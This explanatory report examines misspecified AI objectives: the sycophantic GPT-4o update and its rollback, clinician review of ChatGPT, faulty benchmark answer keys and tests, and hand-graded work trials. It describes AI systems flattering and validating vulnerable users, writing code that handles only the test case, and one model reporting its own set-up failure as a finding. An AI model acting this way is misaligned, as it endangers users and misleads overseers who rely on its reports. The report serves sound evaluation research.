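In the A/B tests, a small number of users tried the candidates. Four employees told the reporters that these users preferred the answers from a version that employees called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The tests counted thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, and training had already rewarded the model for the clicks, so a model that had learned to flatter would be expected to do well. The averages could also hide harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07%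 of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test on 100,000 people would include about 70 such users, too few to noticeably change the average, and some of them might have clicked thumbs-up.

The remaining check was hands-on testing, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Employees talk to the model at length and judge whether it responds as it should. Some said HH "felt" slightly off.

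OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It chose to launch because users in the A/B test had liked the model. Lambert isn't surprised, since AI researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores and hesitate to trust a gut feeling over those scores.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one asked in jest about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the model said the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Fortune reports that on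 Tuesday Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the rollback was complete for free users.

The late-March version that OpenAI went back to was also sycophantic. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, which included that one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If OpenAI first used the thumbs data as a reward in April, that data cannot fully explain the sycophancy. A Wall Street Journal article excerpted by the blogger ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day.

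GPT-4o remained the default until August, when the less flattering GPT-5 replaced it. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so most of these cases probably involved other versions.

### Whether the testers were domain experts

OpenAI describes its testers as "experienced model designers" who had absorbed the Model Spec and relied on judgement and taste. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify them as the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. They were developers, and neither account describes them as clinicians or other outside specialists.

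Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. A member of the team told the Times that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal test report. OpenAI had an interest in describing the warning as vague, and the employees, who spoke months later, may have remembered it as clearer than it was.

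Either way, the case is better evidence for qualitative judgement than for domain expertise. The testers noticed something the scores didn't reflect because they knew how ChatGPT was supposed to behave and read whole conversations instead of averages. Neither account involves a psychiatrist or suicide-prevention worker, so it is unclear whether one would have done better.

A tester's comment that a model seems "slightly off" gives a manager little to weigh against a favourable A/B test. A psychiatrist shown the reply about radio signals might have been able to explain the danger of encouraging someone with possible psychosis to stay off medication, but somebody would first have had to try a prompt like that.

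OpenAI already had some relevant evidence. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested an earlier model on eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. In autumn 2024 the company and specialists in human-computer interaction at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study did not establish that heavy use caused these outcomes, but someone who knew the result had reason to be wary when HH brought people back more often. The product team treated the return rate as an important measure of success, much as Facebook had treated comments.

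There is also a case for the decision to launch. Lambert notes that models often feel odd and that the reason can be very hard to find. Suppose one update in ten is harmful, and testers object to 80% of harmful updates and 20% of harmless ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 26, of which only eight would be harmful. At those rates, an objection would justify spending another week looking for the problem, but not scrapping the update. OpenAI could hardly have known how accurate its testers' objections were, because GPT-4o had received only five major updates in its first year.

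### What OpenAI promised and what it has done since

OpenAI's most important promise in the post-mortem was to block launches over behaviour such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and publish each update's known limitations.

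Progress on evaluations is the easiest for outsiders to check. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two updated models, covered mental health benchmarks, tests with simulated users designed to provoke failures, and cases that real users had flagged.

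The promise about blocking launches is harder to verify because the public seldom sees the models a company holds back. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that in December Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and wanted ChatGPT to top a leaderboard that ranks models by users' preferences. Tangermann interprets this as a return to the methods that had produced sycophancy. It need not be one if the new evaluations can stop a release,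 but Altman's request makes those evaluations more important.

Senior safety staff have also left OpenAI. Gizmodo lists Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. The Next Web reports that Heidecke left in 2026 as OpenAI merged its safety and research groups.

### Clinicians as authors and graders

OpenAI has since brought in many specialists. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped update GPT-5 that October by writing ideal answers, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared over 1,800 responses from the new model and earlier ones. OpenAI also used software to score the new model and the August version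 of GPT-5 on separate sets of difficult conversations.

| Type of conversation | Clinicians: fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o | Software: August GPT-5 compliant | Software: October GPT-5 compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

In the first row, the failure rate measured by the software fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while the clinicians found a drop of 39%. The two drops are only loosely comparable because the conversations and the older models were different. The software checked whether answers complied with OpenAI's written guides to good and bad responses, and developers had used the same guides to train the model. High scores therefore show that the model learned the guides, which may not cover everything a clinician would object to.

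Two other studies give a further reason to trust the clinicians more, although neither tested OpenAI's own grader. In *CounselBench* (2025), 100 mental health professionals evaluated answers to patients' questions. Language models used as judges overrated the answers and overlooked safety concerns the professionals had identified. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compared four such judges with human experts across 70,000 ratings and also found inflated scores, with some unreliability on safety.

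Clinicians are also an imperfect standard. They agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. OpenAI calls this reliability "fair". If OpenAI trains a model on the majority view, it also needs a way to preserve a minority's warning that an answer is dangerous.

In May 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. Clinicians in the company's network helped decide when ChatGPT should create a note and how long the note should matter. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses across separate conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. It does not give the starting rates, so readers cannot tell how often the model still fails. A 39% improvement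 could mean a rise from 40% to 56% or from 70% to 97%.

That September, OpenAI released an open benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most earlier tests focused on emergencies and left out everyday stress and difficult relationships.

Independent testing supports the claim that models have improved. In August 2026 Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published results from over 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of models from several companies. More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the behaviours it measured. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two models from Anthropic and Google. Automated judges scored the conversations, though Transluce checked the judges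 against human labels. Other companies' models improved too, so the results don't show how much OpenAI's clinicians contributed. Recent models would also still help with creative writing when details suggested it was about the user's own suicide.

### An advisory council without a veto

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of outside researchers and experts on technology and mental health. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), members advise and ask questions, while the company remains responsible for decisions. OpenAI had already consulted some members on parental controls, and their comments shaped the wording of alerts to parents whose teenager may be in distress.

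Hours after the introduction, Altman announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, without warning the staff, according to The Decoder. All eight members of the council advised against the feature, the Wall Street Journal found, as recounted in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get access. One member, referring to people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company kept developing the feature, although at one point its age checks mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time.

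OpenAI postponed the launch in early March 2026 and shelved it indefinitely later that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the retreat to all three groups, so the council's influence is hard to separate from that of staff and investors. According to Android Authority, OpenAI now wants to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides.

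## Specialists who re-marked AI benchmarks

When clinicians graded ChatGPT's answers by hand, they found a smaller improvement than OpenAI's scoring software had measured. Specialists have also rechecked the public tests that the industry uses to compare models. They found that some of the answer keys were wrong, and that some of the scoring software accepted work a professional would have sent back.

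A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a fixed scoring method, that many developers use to evaluate models. Customers and regulators want to know how well a model would do work they care about, but a benchmark score is only a proxy for this because it measures how often the model's answers matched a key or passed a test.

A benchmark can act as an objective even if developers never train on it. They try many versions of a model, keep the ones that score well and advertise the results, so the benchmark gradually shapes what they build. Some developers also train models specifically to do well on the benchmark. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to teaching a student to the SAT, an American college admission test.

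AI companies also use benchmark scores when making decisions about safety. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described a coding benchmark as part of the company's system for tracking dangerous abilities. In that system, the ability to do software work unaided was a key component of the "medium" risk level for autonomy. If such a benchmark understates a model's abilities, a company may release a more capable model than it realises.

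### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, created it because leading models were getting nearly everything right on older tests. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, nearly 1,000 people contributed questions. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees, and they competed for $500,000 in prizes.

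*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how contributors tested each question on several leading models and sent only those the models failed to human reviewers. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that went on to review.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, tried its agents on the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam in 2025 and found some of the official answers puzzling. It had the agents search for published evidence on the text-only questions, then asked specialists in the two fields to judge the answers and reasoning for a sample of 150. A post on the forum LessWrong, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), quotes FutureHouse's finding that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% of the answers. FutureHouse gave a margin of 3.7 percentage points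 at 95% confidence, but for 150 questions that is only one standard error, so the 95% range is closer to 22% to 37%.

One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key listed oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this element, and each lasted a fraction of a second. FutureHouse objected that scientists do not count oganesson as terrestrial matter, expect it to be a solid and doubt that it would behave like a noble gas.

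FutureHouse blamed the incentive for contributors. The entry test admitted questions that models failed, whether the question was hard or its answer key was wrong. If contributors submitted 1,000 questions and 50 had wrong keys, models would fail nearly all of those 50, because even a correct answer wouldn't match the key. If models also failed 15% of the 950 sound questions, about 142 of those would pass the test. Questions with wrong keys would then make up 5% of submissions but about 26% of the 192 accepted questions. Trick questions also pass because models fail them, so a contributor who wants a prize has a reason to write them.

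Human reviewers could have removed the bad questions, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The reviewers and the contributors who wrote the questions were domain experts, but the contributors' job was to find something that models got wrong. FutureHouse's specialists had more time and had to check whether the answers were true.

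A contradiction in the literature does not prove that an answer key is wrong, because published papers also contradict one another. FutureHouse also had an interest in finding errors, since wrong keys lower the scores of the agents it builds. But the exam's makers revised their paper in response and ran their own check, which found an error rate of 18% in a subset focused on health. According to the LessWrong post, the rate rises to 25% if one counts the experts' disagreements differently.

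Even an 18% error rate matters more now than it did at first. If 18% of the answer keys were wrong, a model that gave the true answer every time would score only 82%. The best model was far below that in early 2025, at about 8% on the full exam, but by November 2026 Anthropic was reporting 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. As scores approach 82%, one model can beat another by reproducing more of the exam's mistakes.

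FutureHouse released Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of biology and chemistry questions that it had vetted. The exam's makers looked for questions that a web search could answer. According to Scale AI, they checked these by hand, removed the easy ones and replaced some of them with reserve questions. This makes the exam a better test of knowledge and reasoning, but it also removes the questions whose answers are easiest to verify. The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. In October 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on it.

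### Code that passed the tests and failed review

Coding benchmarks seem safer from this problem, because a computer can test whether the code works. In SWE-bench, a model receives a real software project's code and a bug report, and writes a fix. The benchmark then runs tests that the project's developers wrote when they fixed the same bug. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks from 12 projects, after having software developers screen a larger set for unclear descriptions and unfair tests.

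METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked whether code that passed these tests was good enough to use. In practice, a project's *maintainers* decide that when they read each proposed change and either merge it into the project or reject it. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 changes written by AI. According to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*, the maintainers did not know which changes came from AI because METR had mixed in some written by people.

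METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. On average, the share of changes that maintainers would merge was 24 percentage points below the share that passed.

That figure is adjusted for inconsistency among the maintainers, who also rejected some human changes that the projects had actually merged. Suppose, for example, that the maintainers accept 70% of these human changes and 35% of the AI changes that passed the tests. Dividing 35% by 70% gives a corrected acceptance rate of 50% for the AI changes. The uncorrected rejection rate of 65% would overstate how much of the AI's work is unusable, because the maintainers are evidently stricter, or more erratic, in the study than in their normal work.

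Automated tests check the code's outputs for chosen inputs, while maintainers read the change itself and know the rest of the project. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, which output tests don't measure, some because they would break code elsewhere, and some because they did not properly fix the fault. A model could, for example, write code that handles only the case in the test. Maintainers are also responsible for the code they accept, and somebody will need to understand it when the next fault appears.

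METR does not present this as a fundamental limit on what the models can do, because the agents could not read the reviewers' comments and try again, as a human developer would. The agents' changes also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rejection rate is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. METR found weaker evidence that the maintainers' verdicts had been improving more slowly than the test scores, a trend that would matter more for forecasting if it held up.

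Two weeks before METR's note, OpenAI had given up on the same benchmark for nearly the opposite reason. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining tasks were too hard for the models or broken, the company audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that rejected working code.

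Those percentages come to about 138 audited tasks, of which about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests. A model that always wrote working code but failed the faulty tests would score about 84%, and the leading models were already close to that.

The tests were too strict because developers hadn't written them for a benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, another audit of coding benchmarks, explains that developers write such tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues. A test might call a new function by the name the original developer chose. A model that solves the problem but uses another name fails, even though the description didn't specify one.

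OpenAI's second reason was contamination. The projects are public, so models may have been trained on the tasks and their solutions, which OpenAI compares to giving out an exam and its answers beforehand. Contamination could also help a model pass a faulty test by supplying the name it couldn't otherwise have guessed. OpenAI now recommends another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI's separate review, *SWE-bench Verified*, grades the older benchmark "Flawed".

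METR's maintainers found the tests too lenient, while OpenAI found them too strict. Both can be right, because they looked at different cases. OpenAI audited tasks that models tended to fail, where the grading mistakes a reviewer finds will mostly be good code that the tests rejected. METR's main result concerns code that had passed, where the only possible mistake is accepting bad code. Someone would have to review a random sample of both passing and failing code to learn whether the overall score was too high or too low.

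The audit also shows the limits of screening a benchmark in advance. The developers who checked the tasks in 2024 were looking for this kind of unfair test and still missed many. By 2026 OpenAI had a long record of failed attempts at the tasks, so its reviewers knew which tasks to check.

### Epoch's staff grade models on their own jobs

Much professional work has no test that a computer can run. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave AI agents tasks from Ho's own job, and the agents failed all of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* argues for repeating such trials regularly, even though the grading is subjective, because ordinary benchmarks keep having the same problems.

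Epoch ran a larger version in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Epoch gave each of six models about as much background as a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

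Epoch graded the work against a rubric, a list of what it would check in an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%.

Hong and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have completed the easier items on the list. The work on every task would have gone back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check could easily have passed this work, because the experiment ran and produced figures. A researcher who has run such experiments would suspect the set-up first, much as the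 pneumonia doctors knew that treatment explained the low death rate among asthma patients.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November, again with six models. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, though two of Anthropic's models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and kept their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be wary of letting software apply an expert's rubric.

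The two models in Hong's title, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, held the top two places on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, with nearly equal scores. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174. When graded by hand, however, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

An index can hide such a gap because strength in one area offsets weakness in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example from the previous generation. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software benchmarks alone Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. An employer who wanted a programmer and went by the overall score would have chosen the model that was worse at software.

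### How far to trust the graders

The 17-point gap is based on few tasks and on the judgement of a small organisation. If there were ten tasks, and the difference between the two models varied across them with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference would have a standard error of about 8 points and a 17-point gap would be fairly convincing. If the standard deviation were 40 points, the standard error would be about 13 and the gap could well be luck. More tasks would show whether the gap is real, but a person has to grade each one.

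Graders may also be harsher, or more forgiving, when they know that the work comes from AI. Epoch's staff had a particular reason for bias, since they were in effect deciding whether software could replace them. METR's method of mixing in unlabelled human work deals with this well, but it would be harder to use at Epoch, where colleagues might recognise one another's charts. A general prejudice against AI would lower both models' scores, so it can't easily explain why one did so much better than the other. The graders would have to favour one model's style for bias to explain that gap.

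Experts' standards differ, so two specialists might mark the same work differently. METR's maintainers rejected changes that their own projects had accepted. Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's house style. Fable 5.1 crammed the chart with information, whereas an Epoch designer drew a clean, simple one. Another organisation might have wanted the extra detail.

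Rankings also depend on the choice of tasks. Nine days after Epoch's November results, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though, like Epoch, it found Astra weak at software engineering. The GDPx benchmark has 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers, in fields such as chip design, law and finance. Both rankings could be right, but a law firm would learn more from GDPx, and a research group that publishes charts and data tools would learn more from Epoch's results.

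All these results go out of date quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. People judge this by comparing each result to a professional's work. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic has since replaced more than once. METR's staff have the same problem with their own tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

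At Epoch, the top score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, if the two rounds are comparable. Epoch has dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The graders' descriptions of particular mistakes may stay useful longer than the scores. For example, anyone who has read about the pilot experiment can check whether a newer model still mistakes a fault in its own set-up for a discovery.

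## Which structures and review practices brought the failures to light

Epoch's staff could describe a model's mistakes in detail but had no say in how its developer trained the next one. Most of the people who noticed a misspecified objective in the other cases were in a similar position.

| Case | Who saw it, and when | What they had to go on | How they were heard | Could they force a change? | Correction |
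|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia risk | Developers and doctors on the project, before use | Readable rules, knowledge of treatment | Project meeting | Yes, in practice | Before use |
| Care-management score | Outside doctors and economists, during use | Inputs, scores, objective, health records | Talks with the manufacturer, then a journal | No | Repair designed, release unclear |
| Epic sepsis alarm | Researchers at a customer hospital, during use | Scores, patient records, times of orders | Journals and press | No | New version about four years after the first |
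| Collapsed lungs | A radiologist, after publication | Public X-rays, a copy of the model | Research papers | No | Research model, not in use |
| Upstart's loans | A non-profit, then a monitor, during use | Price quotes, then loan data and a replica model | Letter, then a negotiated agreement | No | School variable changed early, Model 2 never adopted |
| JPMorgan's VaR model | Internal reviewers, around launch (they saw only the weak spreadsheets) | Limited back-tests | Formal approval process | Yes, by refusing approval | Old model back after more than three months |
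| Zillow's offers | Pricing specialists, before each offer | Local knowledge | Overrides, which employees say the company limited | In part | Business closed after about three years |
| Facebook's feed | Staff, before and after launch | Surveys, experiments, usage data | Memos to executives | No | "Angry" at zero after 32 months |
| War videos | Archivists, after removal | Their own catalogue | Complaints and press | No | Some videos restored, same errors four years later |
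| Breast-cancer post | The user, after removal | One post | Appeal to the Oversight Board | For the post, not the software | Post restored once the Board took the case |
| ChatGPT update | In-house testers, before release | Long conversations with the model | Internal test reports | No | Rollback five days after release began |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Chemists and biologists, after publication | Answer keys, published research | Public report | No | Paper revised, refined set later |

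Only the pneumonia team and JPMorgan's reviewers could block a model, and JPMorgan's reviewers approved the one they examined. A Facebook employee warned about controversial posts before the 2018 launch, and OpenAI's testers had doubts before the release, but both companies went ahead anyway.

How long a correction took depended little on the quality of the evidence. OpenAI acted within days of the first public complaints, while Facebook had surveys and experiments and still took 32 months to stop rewarding angry reactions. OpenAI and JPMorgan could return to an older version, which is quick and doesn't require anyone to agree on a better objective. Epic had to choose a new label and train a new model. Facebook only had to change a number, but its executives had to accept a possible drop in the metric they had set as the goal.

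### Five structures

A wrong objective is easiest to fix before anyone uses the model, so there is good reason to put specialists on the team that builds it. The pneumonia doctors were on the team, so their explanation came in time. But they didn't volunteer it, and the two former gang members who labelled tweets in Chicago also left out what seemed obvious to them. Specialists on a team seem to need something to react to, such as a strange rule or a colleague who doesn't know the field.

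Reviewers elsewhere in the company can also see a model before release, and some have the authority to block it. Bank regulators ask for effective challenge, which takes both knowledge and authority. In these cases, no group of reviewers had both authority and good evidence. JPMorgan's reviewers had authority but little data, Facebook's staff had data but not much power to block a release, and OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch but tested for other dangers.

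Outside auditors with access to data produced the most convincing evidence. They compared the model's scores with an outcome that the company had not been checking, and they did not depend on the company for their jobs. They usually got access through someone other than the developer. A hospital that had bought the care-management software shared it with Obermeyer's team, and the Michigan researchers worked at a hospital that used the sepsis alarm. Upstart opened its records only after a letter alleging that it was probably breaking the law. But outside audits tend to come after the model has affected many people, and the developer can still reject the auditors' advice.

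Appeals require no data or technical skill, only a person who knows that something went wrong. The Instagram user knew because the post had disappeared, but a patient whom the cost score ranked too low for extra care would probably never learn that the score existed. Appeals are therefore much better at exposing wrongful removals than at finding people a model overlooked. They also tend to correct one decision at a time. The Oversight Board also examined the system behind the removal, but its advice on the software was not binding.

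Some organisations let front-line staff override a model, but the evidence that this corrects its mistakes is weak. The hospital doctors who could disregard the cost score hardly changed who got extra care. A newer trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a language model that raised a red alert when it classified a clinician's documented information as wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the model's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. Even if those included all 195 cases where clinicians fully followed the advice, they also included 521 of the 805 where clinicians did not.

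The same trial found no evidence that the system changed antibiotic prescribing or the treatment of high blood pressure, so it is unclear how much the ignored advice would have helped patients. But the trial does show that an override is poor evidence of a faulty model until someone has checked who was right.

### Who chooses the label

Nearly everyone in the table encountered the model after somebody else had chosen its objective, which seems to be normal. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 papers on building machine-learning systems and counted 44 instances of experts helping to collect or label data, but only four of experts helping to decide what the model should predict and how people should use it. The search covered papers with terms such as "domain expert" in their titles, so if anything the sample should favour projects that took experts seriously.

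Developers may also misread what experts do with the data. *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, 2022) drew on 68 interviews with developers building AI for places with few resources. These developers treated experts such as farmers and radiologists as data collectors who should carry out standard, repeatable tasks. When the data was poor, developers blamed the experts for being lazy, corrupt or non-compliant, and tried to discipline them. Some of the bad data may well have come from careless work, but a field worker who departs from the instructions may also be reacting to a category that doesn't fit. A developer who sees only disobedience won't notice the problem with the category.

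*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how teams settle on a label. Each described past projects and then worked through an invented one. They started with the data they had, tried a label, and adjusted or replaced it until it seemed good enough. They rarely began by defining the intended outcome and collecting data to match. They judged a label by whether it measured the right thing, how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, how easily it would transfer to other places, and what it would cost.

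The data scientists applied some of these criteria more strictly than others. Several had fixed cut-offs for predictive performance, and one used an AUROC of 0.7 to decide whether to continue with a project. They were more willing to compromise on validity, meaning whether the label measured the right thing, which nobody could reduce to a single number. One data scientist working on complications of diabetes found heart problems hard to predict and switched to kidney problems. The inputs included kidney measurements closely related to the new label, which made the model's success less impressive. The data scientist accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter with a model for use in a clinic.

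A team that holds a firm standard for accuracy and a flexible one for validity will tend to choose labels that are easy to predict. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, tested this in an experiment that asked 48 science and engineering students to choose a label for whether COVID-19 had harmed students' mental health or academic performance. The participants knew some machine learning and had lived through the situation, but were not professional experts. They could use any of ten survey answers, alone or in pairs, which gave 55 possible labels. Software quickly trained a model on each label they tried and reported how many of the cases under that label the model caught.

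The participants used different versions of the software. One made no recommendations, one put the most relevant labels first, and one put the most predictable labels first. A fourth favoured labels that no alternative beat on both relevance and predictability. People who saw only performance figures chose labels that were easier to predict but less relevant, even when the software recommended nothing. They started with relevant labels but switched to less relevant ones as they tried to improve their scores. Their final choices were 1.16 standard deviations less relevant than those of people using the fourth version.

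The result is partly circular, because the software calculated relevance by comparing descriptions of the label and the goal, and two versions of the software showed participants that score. But Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured relevance from the participants' own judgements. The experiment is a reason for caution about AI coding tools, which make it easy to try many labels. Trying more labels should help a team that checks what each one means, but it also gives a team more chances to find a bad label with an excellent score.

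An earlier version of Guo, Gotz and Wang (2025) describes a car-finance team that wanted to predict which loan requests dealers would approve. The team didn't have all the dealers' decisions, so it predicted credit scores instead.

Bringing experts in earlier creates its own difficulties. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher's 12 weeks inside a university team building a chatbot that advises instructors on teaching. Teaching consultants wrote example conversations and helped to define a good answer. The consultants grew tired of repetitive tasks, struggled to write evaluation criteria without knowing much about AI, and worried about putting their knowledge into training data. When the team ran short of expert material, the developers generated more data and combined the experts' judgements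 with their own and a language model's.

The consultants had reason to persist because they trusted the university and would be shaping a tool for their own community. Experts hired by a distant company might be less patient. The experience of this one small team suggests that experts' attention runs out quickly, so a developer should not use most of it on routine labelling.

Expert labels can also make a tool look better than it is. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed managers at a major American hospital as they evaluated five AI tools, including some for radiology. Each tool had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried it. The developers had used experts mainly as a source of answers. The managers realized that the labels recorded the experts' conclusions, some highly uncertain,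 but left out how experts deal with that uncertainty in practice.

### What each practice can catch

The most persuasive practice was to measure the intended outcome separately. This quantified the objection, and the maker of the care-management software could check the result on its own patient data. Such measurements can be expensive, but a small sample may be enough to test a cheaper proxy. One data scientist in the interviews by Guerdan and colleagues wanted to know whether new material on a tutoring platform helped weak readers, but had reading-test scores from only a few schools. The data scientist used pupils' work in an early lesson as a proxy for reading ability, then checked it against those scores.

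Reading learned rules exposed only one failure in the table, the pneumonia model's. It caught the failure before any patient was at risk, which is a strong advantage, but few of the other models had rules a person could read.

Examining single cases was far more common. The radiologist looked at misread X-rays, FutureHouse's specialists at exam questions, and OpenAI's testers at conversations. This practice also works on labels, before anyone trains a model. A data scientist classifying animal diseases worked with a vet to compare the written notes on each animal with its label. Over 20 to 30 rounds, they changed the label's definition whenever it misclassified an animal. Another data scientist, at an education company, printed out pupils' essays and asked former teachers, "why did this person give this label?" Reviewers who examine single cases can miss a problem that shows up only across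 many, as the doctors did with the cost score.

The remaining practice is to ask what someone will do when they see the score. This needs no data, so a team can do it before choosing a label. For the pneumonia model, the action was to send a patient home, but the records described patients in hospital. For the sepsis alarm, the action was to call a doctor, who had often already started treatment. For VaR, a high figure gave traders a reason to look for a model that would produce a lower one.

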